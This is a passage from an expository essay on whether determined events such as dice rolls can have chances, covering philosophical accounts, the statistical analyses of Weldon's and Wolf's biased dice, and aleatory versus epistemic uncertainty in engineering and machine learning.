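The third conflict Schaffer finds is with laws. Under the laws of mechanics, tonight's six has a chance of 1, and if all the laws of a deterministic world are like that, none of them yields a chance of one-sixth. Glynn answers that the special sciences have laws too. Suppose a gardener crosses two pea plants that each carry both the round and wrinkled versions of one gene, and both the yellow and green versions of another. Mendel's laws give the offspring a 3/16 chance of having round, green peas, and those laws could hold even if physics determined the result of every cross. Glynn sees no reason to deny that they are laws, since they support predictions and explanations, and Mendel confirmed them in experiments with 29,000 plants.

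Such laws also contain information that the microscopic laws lack, namely how much weight each microscopic state gets. In the toy model, mechanics determines which face each of the twelve states leads to (state 3 leads to a two, for example), but the share of vigorous throws that show a six also depends on the states' weights. With equal weights, a six gets 2/12, or one-sixth. If states 11 and 12, which lead to a six, each had a weight of one-quarter and the other ten states one-twentieth each, a six would get one-half under the same mechanics.

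Glynn avoids contradiction by defining every chance relative to a level, much as Lewis defined it relative to a time. A six on tonight's roll can then have a chance of one-sixth at the level of dice games and 1 at the level of mechanics.

List and Pivato go further and redraw the possible histories for each level. In the exact description, the toy model has twelve histories from release to rest, and none branches. In the coarse description, it has one beginning, "a vigorous throw", with six possible endings. The model is therefore deterministic at the exact level and indeterministic at the coarse level. List and Pivato call it a category mistake to ask for the coarse-level chance of a six given state 11, since state 11 doesn't exist in the coarse description.

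There can also be levels in between. Suppose that all twelve states have equal weight, and that states 1 to 6 have a slow spin and states 7 to 12 a fast one.

| Description of tonight's throw | Exact states it covers | Faces still open | Chance of a six |
|---|---|---|---|
| A vigorous throw | 1 to 12 | All six | 1/6 |
| A vigorous throw with a fast spin | 7 to 12 | Four, five and six | 1/3 |
| A throw in state 11 | 11 | Six | 1 |

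In some systems, no finite set of labels removes the branching. List and Pivato describe a chaotic process, like the doubling process described earlier, whose state is a number between 0 and 1. If observers record only whether the number is in the lower or upper half, either half can come next at every step, as in a series of coin tosses. Recording the quarter or eighth instead still leaves two possible continuations at each step. A die is less extreme because it stops after a few bounces. If its basins have smooth boundaries, a sufficiently detailed finite description would determine the face in almost every roll.

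List and Pivato also give a test for distinguishing chance from ignorance at any level. If adding the complete history at that level turns a probability into 0 or 1, the probability was only epistemic. After a gambler throws two dice behind a screen, the gambler can see whether both show a one, but somebody on the other side still has a credence of 1/36 that they do. That credence is epistemic, because the coarse history already includes how the dice landed. Before the throw, the complete coarse history would have left the 1/36 unchanged, so List and Pivato count it as a chance. They argue that a critic who calls both probabilities epistemic can no longer distinguish between them.

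The two cases do differ, but the critic can describe the difference as one between kinds of ignorance. Looking behind the screen would remove one kind, while removing the other would require knowing the exact launch state. The test also makes chances very easy to find. If we describe the Moon only as being somewhere in its orbit, an eclipse next month can count as a matter of chance at that level. List and Pivato accept that their account doesn't require a level to be objective or natural. They say that chances at a level we could easily do without would be a mere curiosity, and that many coarse descriptions are indispensable in practice. This separates the die from the eclipse, but only by appealing to what people can measure and calculate.

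Glynn also uses the link between chance and causation to argue against the incompatibilist. A cause normally raises the chance of its effect, as when a weight hidden opposite the six makes a six more probable. This means that the chance of a six given that someone loaded the die is higher than its chance given that nobody did. In a deterministic world where every chance is 0 or 1, one of those conditions has a chance of 0, and calculating a probability given that condition would mean dividing by zero. Incompatibilists can instead ask how the die would have landed without the weight. Glynn treats the causal argument as secondary to the one about laws.

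### Chance relative to evidence, or to a way of throwing

Handfield and Wilson replace levels with an evidence base, the facts we hold fixed when we ask for a chance. If we include the whole past in full detail, we get Lewis's chances, which are all 0 or 1 in a deterministic world. If we include only coarser facts, chances between 0 and 1 are possible. In poker without betting or discarding, the order of the deck already fixes the winner. Television broadcasts nevertheless show each player's chance of winning, calculated from the visible cards.

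On this account, the evidence base for a chance depends on what the speakers in a conversation count as knowable. At a poker table, a player could know which cards are face up but not, without cheating, the order of the deck. So an honest gambler can truly say that they have a 50 per cent chance of winning, while a cheat who has arranged the deck can truly say that the honest gambler has no chance. They don't contradict each other, because they are talking about different chances.

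The compatibilist can therefore say that the different probabilities the roulette players Ana, Ben and Cleo gave the same five pockets can all be chances. Each is relative to what a person could know by sitting down, by watching a tilted wheel or by timing the ball. Handfield and Wilson prove that chances like these never conflict as guides if they meet a condition called alignment. Alignment requires that, when one evidence base contains everything in another, updating the coarser chance on the extra facts gives the finer one. In the toy model, learning that the throw had a fast spin raises the chance of a six from 2/12 to (2/12) ÷ (6/12), or one-third, which matches the chance in the table. For anyone who knows the finer chance, it therefore overrides the coarser one.

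The evidence base consists of what people could know, not what they do know, so this is not quite the view that probabilities only describe information. A poker player who forgets to look at their cards doesn't change the chance. There must also be a true theory that links the evidence to a probability, or no chance exists relative to that evidence base. But on this account, which chance we are talking about depends partly on human abilities. If the casino gave everyone a fast camera and a computer, people there could no longer truly say that tonight's six had a chance of one-sixth, although nothing about the dice would have changed. Handfield and Wilson would say that the word "chance" now referred to a different chance.

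Their account also leaves open whether a die that has landed under a cup can still have a chance of one-sixth. They suspect that most people who haven't heard the score of a football match would accept talk of a team's chance of having won it. List and Pivato would call that probability epistemic.

*A unified interpretation of probability* (Vervoort, September 2026) revives the frequency theory of the mathematician Richard von Mises and makes probability relative to the conditions of an experiment. In Vervoort's view, an outcome has a numerical probability only if people can repeat the experiment in similar conditions and the frequency of the outcome then settles down. The conditions have three parts, which for a die are the die itself, the hand or machine that throws it, and the table on which it lands. Changing any of them can change the probabilities. If someone always sets the die down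 with the ace on top, the ace has a probability of 1 and the other faces 0. Putting glue on the table or throwing the die under water could also change the probability of one sixth.

These conditions include only what an experimenter could write in a protocol for others to follow, such as roughly how to throw the die, so they leave out the exact launch state of each throw. A determined die can therefore have an objective probability of one-sixth, if repeated throws under the protocol give a six that often. In the toy model, this requires the casino's throws to be spread suitably over the twelve states. If the protocol specified state 11, the probability would be 1. Vervoort's account fits how people test dice and explains why different laboratories get the same figures. But it gives the probability of a six for a repeatable kind of throw, while Lewis and Schaffer were asking about the chance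 of a six on one particular throw. Vervoort also accepts that whether we call an event probabilistic or deterministic depends on what we know.

### Reasonable expectations carried through mechanics

Gallow combines mechanics with standards of reasonable belief. His account builds on the method of arbitrary functions, which derives stable probabilities from almost any smooth spread of launches, but needs some spread to start with. He takes this from the credences that would be reasonable for someone with no evidence about the launch. The chance of a six is then the credence that this person, once told the correct dynamics, would give to the six's basin. As a formula,

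Ch(six) = *f*(launches that lead to a six | the dynamics)

where *f* is a reasonable starting credence. Gallow doesn't assume that every launch deserves the same credence. He assumes only that, without evidence, it would be unreasonable to have very different credences in launches that are almost the same.

The formula contains a claim about the world and a claim about what it is reasonable to expect. A casino accused of using a loaded die can't defend itself by saying that nobody knew about the load, because the load changes the basins and hence the chance. Gallow therefore holds that such a chance is partly, but not only, a matter of ignorance.

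On this account, one outcome can have several chances. Gallow imagines a slot machine that generates pseudorandom numbers between 0 and 1 and pays out if a number falls between 0.222 and 0.223. A starting number determines the whole sequence. The casino's owners chose that number by rolling a die to pick one of six candidates, and only the third candidate leads to a payout on the 300th pull. If we begin with the starting number, almost any smooth spread of credence over its possible values gives that payout a chance of about 1/1000, but if we begin with the launch of the die, the chance is one sixth.

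Gallow accepts both the 1/1000 chance and the one-sixth chance, but somebody who knows the whole story should have a credence of one-sixth. Given 6,000 such machines, they should expect about 1,000 payouts, not 6. The fact that exactly one of the six candidates pays out is inadmissible for the 1/1000 chance, because it is evidence about the starting number, but admissible for the one-sixth chance, because it is not evidence about how the die was thrown. The account therefore explains which chance to follow without a separate rule such as "use the earliest cause", which gives the wrong answer if we trace the six candidates back to how the owners picked them.

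The philosopher Barry Loewer asked how anyone's ignorance of a gas's exact state could help explain what the gas does. Gallow agrees that credences don't move molecules or dice. In his view, the dynamics explain why sixes come up about a sixth of the time, and reasonable credences show only that we should expect this result. This is a fair answer, but as with tossed coins, the dynamics explain the frequency only together with the spread of the actual launches.

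### One probability distribution for the whole universe

Loewer and the philosopher David Albert look for the source of that spread at the beginning of the universe. As Glynn explains, Albert assumes that Newton's laws of motion hold, that the universe began in a state of low entropy (roughly, a highly ordered one), and that probability is distributed uniformly over all the exact states in which such a universe could have begun. Albert argues that statistical mechanics, the theory that explains heat and pressure by the motion of molecules, follows from these assumptions.

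The same assumptions would give a probability for a die. If *M* is a coarse description of the world up to tonight's throw, then

Ch(six | *M*) = *μ*(*M* and then a six) / *μ*(*M*)

where *μ* measures the share of possible first states that lead to the events in brackets. Every first state that leads to a vigorous throw tonight leads to one of the twelve launches. If each launch receives an equal share, a six has a probability of one-sixth. The weights that mechanics left out of the toy model now come from a single assumption about the whole universe, although nobody could actually calculate them for a real die.

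The universe had only one first state, so it is unclear what a probability distribution over first states describes. Loewer's answer relies on Lewis's theory that the laws of nature are the summary of the world's history that best balances simplicity, informativeness and fit with the facts. Loewer argues that Albert's three assumptions form such a summary, so the distribution is itself a law and the probabilities that follow from it are chances.

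Schaffer proposes a rival summary consisting of Newton's laws and the exact first state. It implies every detail of history, including the result of every die roll. It is hard to judge whether this summary is simple enough to count as the best one. Hoefer points out that Lewis's theory leaves open whether the exact first state adds one statement to the summary, an infinite amount of complexity, or something in between. Glynn replies that the rival is less informative in the sense Lewis intended, because it gives no guidance on what to expect in general kinds of situations, such as a vigorous throw.

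If laws are summaries, compatibilists can also answer Eagle's argument about what is settled. Suppose that every die in the world showed a six from tonight onwards. The best summary of all history might then no longer give a six a chance of one sixth. The laws therefore depend partly on the future, so the past and the laws don't settle the future in advance. Eagle considers this reply principled, since almost all compatibilists already hold some such view of laws. Its drawback is that it leaves unsettled tonight whether Newton's laws are true, even in a world where no object ever breaks them. People who think that laws govern events, and don't merely summarise them, will not accept this reply.

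The philosopher Heather Demarest interprets the distribution without requiring laws to be summaries. On her reading, the deterministic universe had one real chance event, which settled its first state, and all later probabilities derive from the chances of that event. The one-sixth therefore comes from a chance in the full sense, but that chance event happened long before tonight's roll. By Lewis's standard, the first state is now part of the past, so tonight's six has a chance of 1. The players are much like someone looking at a cup with a die under it, because the only chancy throw is over and they haven't seen how it came out.

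Critics object that all such chances merely reflect ignorance. Eagle reports that Schaffer regards them as a kind of epistemic probability, though one with good scientific credentials. The objection is partly right, because the one-sixth in the formula above depends on using the coarse description *M* and leaving out state 11. Adding state 11 changes the chance to 1, and the main reason for leaving it out is that nobody at the table could discover it. But the relation between *M* and the one-sixth doesn't depend on what anyone knows. If Loewer is right about laws, this relation follows from patterns in the world's actual history, and people can be wrong about it, as they can about Mendel's ratios.

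### Disagreements about the word and about the world

Gallow points out that some of this dispute may be only verbal. An incompatibilist could write "epistemic probability" wherever a compatibilist writes "chance" about a determined event, and then accept the same claims. In the toy casino, both could agree that state 11 leads to a six and that a sixth of vigorous throws land on six. Both could also agree that a player who knows only that the throw was vigorous should have a credence of one-sixth in a six, while someone who knew the exact state should be certain of the result. They would then disagree only about whether to call the one-sixth a "chance".

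Ordinary usage doesn't settle whether a determined roll can have a chance of one sixth. Handfield and Wilson emphasise that dice and cards would remain games of chance whatever physicists discovered, and people who talk about the chance of a six rarely have an opinion about determinism. But Gallow admits that it is very hard to see a toss by Diaconis's coin machine as a matter of chance, even though a person could launch the coin in exactly the same way. Eagle notes that if the meaning of "chance" depends on context, merely mentioning determinism may create a context in which the incompatibilist is right.

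Some disagreements would remain even if both sides stopped using the word "chance". Loewer and his opponents disagree about whether laws summarise events or govern them, and about whether a probability distribution over initial states of the universe can be a law. Demarest's reading adds a claim about how the universe began. These disputes are about what the world is like, although no experiment with dice could resolve them. Another is whether our universe is deterministic, which depends on which version of quantum mechanics is true.

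Gallow's account is also open to disagreement about what is reasonable, because it requires that some credences about a launch be unreasonable for a person without evidence. De Finetti required only that credences be coherent, so he would have allowed that person to favour states 11 and 12 for no reason. Someone who agrees with him can accept every fact about the casino, its dice and their frequencies, and still deny that a newcomer to the table ought to have a credence of one-sixth.

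## Weldon's and Wolf's dice and the difference between bias and noise

A newcomer to a dice table may have good reason to give each face a credence of one-sixth, but someone who records enough rolls can check whether each face comes up that often. Two nineteenth-century scientists kept such records, and in both sets some faces came up too often for fair dice. The dice had a bias, a lasting difference between the probabilities of the faces. Noise, the variation from one roll to the next, would have hidden that bias in a short game.

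### Weldon's fives and sixes

The British biologist and statistician Raphael Weldon threw twelve dice 26,306 times and counted the fives and sixes in each throw. According to Quantargo's *Weldon's Dice Data*, he reported the results in a letter to Francis Galton on 2 February 1894. Fair dice should show a five or a six one-third of the time (about 0.3333), but Dimitriadis and colleagues give the observed share as about 0.3377.

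The excess of 0.0044 looks trivial, but it comes from 315,672 individual results. The standard error, which is the typical gap between an observed share and the true probability, is

√(⅓ × ⅔ / 315,672) ≈ 0.00084

The excess is therefore 5.2 standard errors. Fair dice would produce a gap that large, in either direction, about once in five million repeats of the whole experiment.

In a single throw of twelve dice, this bias adds only 0.05 to the average number of fives and sixes, while chance typically moves the number up or down by 1.6. The expected excess reaches two standard errors only after about 3,900 throws. If Weldon had stopped after a few hundred throws, he would have had no reason to suspect bias.

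Larsen notes in *Weldon's Dice Experiment, New Editors, and Much More* that Karl Pearson used these data when he developed the chi-square statistic, which measures how badly a set of counts fits a hypothesis. It is the sum, over all possible results, of the squared difference between the observed and expected counts divided by the expected count. For a fair six-sided die, the statistic averages 5 and exceeds 11.1 one time in twenty.

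More than a century after Weldon, Zac Labby repeated the experiment as a project for a course on the history of statistics at the University of Chicago. He built a machine that threw twelve dice 26,306 times, as Weldon had. Dimitriadis and colleagues report that each face came up close to one-sixth of the time, which they say strengthened the suspicion that Weldon's dice were badly made. Slight defects in Labby's dice could still be detectable, because in a run this long a face whose probability was 0.002 too high would typically exceed its expected count by three standard deviations.

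Labby changed both the dice and the throwing, so the comparison alone can't show which caused Weldon's excess, but the direction of the excess points to the dice. *A Passion for Tossing Dice* (2011) explains that makers of ordinary dice hollow out the spots, which removes more material from the six than from the one on the opposite side. The lighter side tends to end up on top. Makers of casino dice avoid this by filling the holes with paint as heavy as the plastic they drilled out. An old textbook, *An Introduction to the theory of statistics*, warns that cheap dice are seldom true cubes and that deeply cut marks can unbalance them. Throwing could explain the excess only if the dice had usually started the same way up, since a throw slightly favours the face that was lowest at the start.

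### Wolf's white die

The Swiss astronomer Rudolf Wolf published dice experiments between 1850 and 1893. In one, he rolled a white die and a red die together 20,000 times. Jaynes later used the results for the white die to work out what was wrong with it. Rau goes through the analysis in *Statistical Mechanics in a Nutshell*.

| Upper face | Times observed | Expected from a fair die | Expected with Jaynes's two defects |
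|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3,246 | 3,333 | 3,287 |
| 2 | 3,449 | 3,333 | 3,393 |
| 3 | 2,897 | 3,333 | 2,823 |
| 4 | 2,841 | 3,333 | 2,915 |
| 5 | 3,635 | 3,333 | 3,731 |
| 6 | 3,932 | 3,333 | 3,852 |

With a fair die, each count would have a standard deviation of about 53. The count of sixes is 11 standard deviations above the expected value, and the count of fours is 9 below it. Rau estimates the probability that a fair die would depart this far from equal frequencies at about 10⁻⁵⁶.

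Jaynes suggested two defects. The hollowed spots would shift the centre of gravity away from the high numbers, as in Weldon's dice, so the probability of a face should rise steadily with its number. The second defect comes from cutting the cube, because a craftsman can easily make two dimensions equal but the last cut tends to leave the third slightly different. Threes and fours were both rare, so Jaynes inferred that the die was longest between those two faces. A die resting on its 3 or 4 would then have a slightly higher centre of gravity and be less stable.

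In mathematical form, the probability of face *i* is proportional to

exp(*a*(*i* − 3.5)) × *c*

where *a* measures the effect of the spots, and *c* is one number for faces 3 and 4 and 1 for the rest. Jaynes chose the two unknowns so that the average roll (3.598) and the combined share of threes and fours (28.7 per cent) matched the data. The last column of the table shows the result. Chi-square falls from 271 for a fair die to 9.4 for a die with both defects. The length alone would bring it down to 72, and the spots alone to about 200, so the badly cut side was the larger fault.

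Rau gives the improved fit a probability of about 2.5 per cent, still below the usual 5 per cent threshold, and suggests that the die may have had another, very small imperfection.

Jaynes had only the frequencies, with no measurements of the die. He also looked at the data before deciding which side was too long, which makes the second defect easier to fit. But two adjustable numbers can't fit every possible set of six frequencies. If the spots bias the die, ones, twos, fives and sixes should become steadily more common in that order, and they do. Fours should also be slightly more common than threes. Wolf rolled 56 fewer fours than threes, a gap small enough to be luck.

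*Wolf's Dice* compares a perfectly fair die with one whose faces could have any probabilities, and finds that the second makes Wolf's counts about 10⁵⁰ times more probable. One reader objected that no real die is perfectly fair, so there was no point in testing for it. The author replied that "unbiased" stands for dice very close to fair. The objection still matters for long runs, because with enough rolls every real die would fail a test of exact fairness, and the size of the bias then matters more than whether there is one.

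The bias in Wolf's die has little effect on a single roll but a large effect over many rolls. Someone who always bets on six would win 19.7 per cent of the time, instead of 16.7 per cent with a fair die. Knowing all six frequencies reduces the uncertainty about the next roll, measured by entropy, by only 0.4 per cent. Over 10,000 rolls, however, the expected number of sixes is 1,966 instead of 1,667, a difference of eight standard deviations.

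### Dice with defects that people built in

Experimenters can test explanations like Jaynes's by giving dice known defects. Kinney and colleagues printed cubes with weights in chosen corners, in 23 different arrangements, and a machine rolled them 515,754 times. Let Δ be the number of weighted corners touching the table minus the number at the top. The probability of coming to rest that way up was roughly proportional to

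exp(*β*Δ)

with *β* about 0.30 for dice with two weights. If the two weights are in neighbouring corners, the formula gives a 27 per cent probability of landing on either of the two faces that contain both, and 8 per cent for each of the opposite faces. Moving mass inside a cube therefore changes the frequencies in the direction that Jaynes assumed for the spots.

With six weights, *β* fell to 0.16, so each extra weight at the bottom had less effect. The fully weighted dice also settled fastest on film, so the researchers suggested that the bias depends partly on how quickly a die loses energy, though they didn't measure this directly.

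In *Cuboidal Dice and Gibbs Distributions*, Riemer, Stoyan and Obreschkow (2013) tested a wooden block with unequal sides, measuring 13 by 20 by 23 millimetres. When they threw it from a leather cup onto a wooden table, one of its two largest faces came up 64 per cent of the time. This rose to 86 per cent when they dropped it from a metre onto polished steel. As with Jaynes's jar lid, the frequencies depended on the throw as well as the object.

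Their formula also gives a rough estimate of how badly cut Wolf's die was. In the formula, a face is less probable the higher the centre of gravity is when that face is on top, and a single number describes how the die is thrown. If Wolf's throws resembled those in either of their two experiments, his die would have been about 4 to 8 per cent longer between the 3 and the 4 than in the other directions, a difference he could have measured with a ruler.

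### Why the label matters for a forecast

Until someone analysed Wolf's die, its surplus of sixes could have passed for part of the randomness of dice. The analysis showed that the surplus was a property of that particular die, which someone could measure, correct or bet on. Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen classify uncertainty by whether the modeller can hope to reduce it, so under their definition the uncertainty about the surplus can change from aleatory to epistemic. They argue that this modelling choice has practical consequences, because an unknown that many components share makes their failures dependent.

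A die shows how this works. Suppose a forecaster wants to know how many sixes will come up in 10,000 rolls. If the probability of a six is exactly one-sixth, the expected number is 1,667 and the standard deviation is

√(10,000 × ⅙ × ⅚) ≈ 37

Now suppose the forecaster is unsure about this particular die, and the probability of a six could easily be 0.01 higher or lower. That difference applies to every roll, so over 10,000 rolls it shifts the expected number of sixes by 100. The uncertainty about the die therefore contributes a standard deviation of 100. Combined with the roll-to-roll standard deviation of 37, this gives √(37² + 100²), or about 107.

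| Number of rolls | Standard deviation from roll-to-roll variation | From the uncertainty about the die | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3.7 | 1 | 3.9 |
| 10,000 | 37 | 100 | 107 |
| 1,000,000 | 373 | 10,000 | 10,007 |

Random variation in the total grows only with the square root of the number of rolls, because lucky and unlucky rolls partly cancel. An error in the probability adds up in the same direction with every roll, so its effect grows in proportion to the number of rolls. The two are equal at about 1,400 rolls.

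A forecaster who treated everything as independent noise would be 95 per cent confident of seeing between 1,592 and 1,741 sixes. If the uncertainty about the die follows a bell curve, the actual count would fall outside that range almost half the time. A 95 per cent range that includes this uncertainty runs from about 1,453 to 1,880.

Suppose the forecaster instead uses a new die for every roll, from a factory where the probability of a six varies from die to die, again by about 0.01. The forecaster is as uncertain about each single roll as before, but the standard deviation of the total goes back to 37 because the dice that favour a six offset those that don't. With one die, every roll shares the same unknown probability, which creates a correlation of about 0.0007 between any two rolls. That is too small to notice in a short game, but over 10,000 rolls it nearly triples the standard deviation.

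In engineering, an unknown shared by a component and its backup can make them more likely to fail together. Suppose a plant floods only if two pumps both fail, and each has a 10 per cent probability of failing. If the failures are independent, the probability of a flood is 1 per cent. But suppose both pumps come from one batch, which is equally likely to be good (each pump fails independently with probability 2 per cent) or bad (18 per cent). Each pump still fails with probability 10 per cent overall, but the probability that both fail rises to 1.64 per cent. Buying the pumps from separate, unrelated batches would bring it back to 1 per cent.

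These examples support Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen's conclusion, but they also show that the labels "epistemic" and "aleatory" are an imperfect guide. Ignorance about each of 10,000 different dice is epistemic, yet it does no harm to a forecast of their total. A gust of wind that strikes a whole street is usually called aleatory, yet it can make the failures of all the roofs dependent. A forecaster needs to ask which unknowns the rolls or components share, and the two labels help only as far as they prompt that question.

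The labels are more useful for deciding what to investigate. Wolf's 20,000 rolls would give the probability of a six with his die to within about 0.003. In a forecast of the number of sixes in the next 10,000 rolls, uncertainty about the die would then contribute a standard deviation of 28 and roll-to-roll variation one of 40, which combine to 49 because it is their squares that add. Recording more rolls would reduce only the uncertainty about the die, and reducing the roll-to-roll variation would require measuring each launch.

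Aleatory and epistemic uncertainty usually occur together. *Aleatory and epistemic uncertainty in reliability analysis* (Li, Valdebenito and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of wind loads on buildings. Engineers treat the wind as aleatory but estimate its long-term behaviour from limited historical data, so their description of its randomness is also uncertain. For earthquake risk, the National Academies' *Treatment of Uncertainty* describes a method designed by the Senior Seismic Hazard Analysis Committee, which insisted on keeping the two kinds separate and showing users all of the epistemic uncertainty. Users could not tell from a single combined figure how much further research might change it.

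Other writers still treat the label as a fact about nature. Kutej and Rass (2026), in *Methods for Uncertainty Representation in Risk Management*, define aleatory uncertainty as objective and say that it persists even under complete information. One of their examples is the variation in how long components last. But some of that variation may come from flaws that an X-ray could reveal, just as some of the variation in Wolf's results came from a side that was cut too long. Their definition fits uncertainty that more records of the same kind can't remove. Persisting under complete information is a much stronger condition, and neither the components nor the dice have been shown to meet it.

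### What a long record can reveal

Whether a long record of throws exposes a bias depends on what the experimenter records. In an earlier experiment, Wolf threw two dice 100,000 times. A passage reprinted in *another runner in the night* (2009) gives the share of throws in which the dice showed different numbers as 0.83533, compared with 0.83333 expected from fair dice. This close match is weak evidence that both dice were fair, because if one die is fair, the expected share is exactly five-sixths however biased the other is. Even two copies of Wolf's white die would lower it only to 0.8311, a difference of less than two standard errors after 100,000 throws.

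Willard Longcor, an enthusiast who offered his results to the Harvard statistician Frederick Mosteller, threw 219 dice 20,000 times each and recorded whether each result was odd or even. Opposite faces of a standard die add up to seven, so one is always odd and the other even, and a die that is too long in one direction still gives odd and even results equally often. Longcor could therefore detect the effect of hollow spots but not the larger fault in Wolf's die.

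His record was better for detecting dependence between rolls, because he also counted runs, which are unbroken strings of similar results. If each roll tended to repeat the one before, there would be too many long runs, even if odd and even numbers were equally common. According to *A Passion for Tossing Dice*, the casino dice came very close to the theory. But Mosteller found that slightly unusual results turned up more often than the classical theory suggests, and advised more caution in interpreting tests. That is a reason to give little weight to the 2.5 per cent left over in Wolf's data, though it hardly affects the 10⁻⁵⁶.

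Two dice can also depend on each other even when each looks fair on its own. Ethier (2025), in *Testing for dice control at craps*, discusses players who claim they can throw dice in a way that avoids a total of seven. In one proposed model, the player starts both dice in the same position, with a 2 on top and a 4 in front, and tries to make them turn together. Some throws that would have given 2 and 5, or 3 and 4, then become doubles. Each die still shows every face one-sixth of the time, but sevens become rarer. With perfect control, their probability would fall from 6/36 to 2/36. Detecting this requires recording the results as pairs, because each die's results would look fair separately.

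Ethier takes no position on whether anyone has such control. In a public test in 2004, two players threw 74 sevens in 500 throws, where 83 were expected. Players without any control would throw 74 or fewer about 14 per cent of the time. The test was far too short to rule out a useful skill. In the model just described, a player breaks even by reducing sevens from one roll in 6 to about one in 6.13 on the rolls where they are trying to avoid them. Detecting a change that small at two standard errors would take around 46,000 such rolls.

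As the patternless digits of pi suggest, no record of results, however long, can show whether each roll was determined. Suppose one die's result is fixed at release, but launches vary so that the rolls are independent and each face has a probability of one-sixth. Another die's rolls are also independent, with the same probabilities, but each result stays open until the last bounce. Any particular list of 10,000 results has a probability of 1 in 6¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ with either die, so the list can't be evidence for one over the other.

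Mosteller and his colleagues compared Longcor's dice throws with throws simulated on a computer, whose random-number generator turned out to be faulty. The test revealed a pattern in the generator's output, but not that the generator was deterministic. A better generator would be just as deterministic and would pass the same test.

Finding the cause of a bias doesn't tell us whether rolls are truly random either. A die that is longer between its 3 and 4 faces rolls those numbers less often whether mechanics fixes each result or only its probability.

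## When a machine-learning model may call an outcome irreducible

A machine-learning model is a program that learns from recorded examples to predict an outcome from inputs. For example, it might predict an object's distance using the colours in a photograph. As people add examples, the model's errors usually shrink for a while and then level off. Many researchers call the remaining uncertainty aleatoric, which they define as irreducible. Whether they are justified in calling it irreducible depends on how they have tried to reduce it.

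### How "aleatoric" came to mean "irreducible"

Machine learning took both labels from engineering and statistics. According to *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (Young, 2026), the field's most cited definition comes from *What Uncertainties Do We Need in Bayesian Deep Learning for Computer Vision?* (Kendall and Gal, 2017). Kendall and Gal wrote that epistemic uncertainty can be "explained away given enough data", while aleatoric uncertainty, such as noise in a camera's sensor, remains however much data people collect. Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen had allowed that a better model could also reduce epistemic uncertainty, but this definition mentions only data.

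Kendall and Gal built networks that estimate the distance of every point in a photograph. For each point, the network gives a distance and a spread *σ*, which is its own estimate of how far off that distance may be. In its simplest form, the penalty that training tries to minimise is

*e*² / (2*σ*²) + ln *σ*

where *e* is the actual error. If the error is 4 metres, the penalty is 8 with a spread of 1 metre, 1.9 with a spread of 4, and 4.6 with a spread of 100. The network therefore does best by giving a spread that matches its usual error, and nobody has to tell it which points are noisy. It gave large spreads to distant objects, reflective surfaces and the edges where one object hides another. Points with a large spread also have less influence on training, which protects the network from bad measurements.

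But the formula depends only on the size of the error. Sensor noise increases *σ*, and so does a regular pattern that this network fails to learn. A large *σ* therefore shows that the network predicts a point badly, but not why.

To support their definition, Kendall and Gal trained a network on a quarter, half and all of 400 outdoor photographs. The epistemic part of its uncertainty fell from 7.73 to 4.38 and then 2.78, while the aleatoric part stayed close to 0.5. In a second task, labelling the objects in street scenes, the aleatoric part was less steady, at 0.106, 0.156 and 0.111. It rose to 0.264 when the network that had been trained on all the street scenes labelled indoor rooms. This rise conflicts with their conclusion that aleatoric uncertainty does not increase for unfamiliar images.

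These experiments varied the number of photographs but not the information in each one. A second camera beside the first would make distances easier to judge. On a poster about the same work, Kendall and Gal wrote that "increased sensor precision" can explain away aleatoric uncertainty.

*Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, a widely cited survey by Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2019), defines aleatoric uncertainty as the irreducible part of uncertainty and epistemic uncertainty as the reducible part. Its example of epistemic uncertainty is whether the Swahili word "kichwa" means head or tail. Someone who knows no Swahili may be as unsure about this as about a coin toss, but a dictionary would settle it. Its example of aleatoric uncertainty is the coin toss itself, which no further information could make more predictable "except Laplace's demon", the usual name for the intellect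 Laplace imagined.

That exception is a large one, because the demon needs only the launch, the surroundings and the laws of mechanics to predict a coin, and a fast camera can supply part of that. Hüllermeier and Waegeman show two groups of examples that overlap when plotted by one measurement but separate completely when a second is added. They conclude that whether uncertainty counts as reducible depends on the inputs, the possible outcomes and the kinds of model under consideration. Adding measurements lowers aleatoric uncertainty, but it raises epistemic uncertainty because a model with more inputs is harder to fit and needs more examples.

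### What remains once the inputs are known

Entropy makes this dependence exact. If an outcome *Y* has possible results with probabilities *p*, its entropy in bits is

*H*(*Y*) = −Σ *p* log₂ *p*

A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit, a fair die has log₂ 6, or 2.585 bits, and a certain outcome has none. *H*(*Y* | *X*) is the average entropy that remains for someone who knows the inputs *X*. If that person also learns a new measurement *Z*, the remaining entropy is

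*H*(*Y* | *X*, *Z*) = *H*(*Y* | *X*) − *I*(*Y*; *Z* | *X*)

The last term, the conditional mutual information, is the average number of bits *Z* adds about the outcome once *X* is known. It is never negative, and it is zero only when *Z* adds nothing.

The table applies this to one roll of a fair die. The probabilities for the starting face and the video are illustrative.

| Known before the bet | Probability of the likeliest face | Remaining entropy (bits) |
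|---|---|---|
| Only that the die is fair | 16.7% | 2.585 |
| Which face was lowest at the start | 20% | 2.58 |
| Video until late in the roll | 90% | 0.70 |
| Video until after the last tip | 100% | 0 |

In the second row, the other five faces have 16 per cent each, so knowing the starting face removes only about 0.005 bits of entropy. In the third row they have 2 per cent each, and the entropy is −0.9 log₂ 0.9 − 0.1 log₂ 0.02, or 0.70 bits, so watching the video removes almost 1.9 bits. The video has to run until late in the roll, because Dimitriadis and colleagues' forecasts from film were good only about a tenth of a second ahead.

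*H*(*Y* | *X*) also limits how well any model can predict *Y* from the inputs *X*. If we score each forecast by −log₂ of the probability it gave to the actual outcome, no model that uses only *X* can have a long-run average score below *H*(*Y* | *X*). Training on more examples brings a model closer to this limit, and adding a new measurement to *X* can lower it.

Knowing the true frequencies of Wolf's white die would improve a forecaster's average score by only about a hundredth of a bit, and another million rolls would add almost nothing. The remaining uncertainty would look irreducible to anyone who recorded only the results, but filming the throws could still remove most of it.

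Calling an outcome "irreducible" can therefore be a precise claim if it comes with a list of measurements. It then means that *I*(*Y*; *Z* | *X*) is zero for every *Z* on the list. Without a list, the claim covers every possible measurement. If classical mechanics is true, that broader claim is false for a die, because knowing the exact launch and surroundings would reduce the entropy to zero. For the decay of a single radium atom in a known state, physicists know of no measurement that would reduce the entropy at all.

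A small reduction in entropy can be worth a lot of money. The outcome of an American roulette wheel has an entropy of 5.25 bits. If Cleo's forecast errors follow a bell curve, timing the ball removes only about 0.1 bits, but this turns a losing bet into a very profitable one. So it is risky to dismiss the remaining uncertainty as noise just because a new measurement explains little of it.

### Coins, dice and roulette in recent papers

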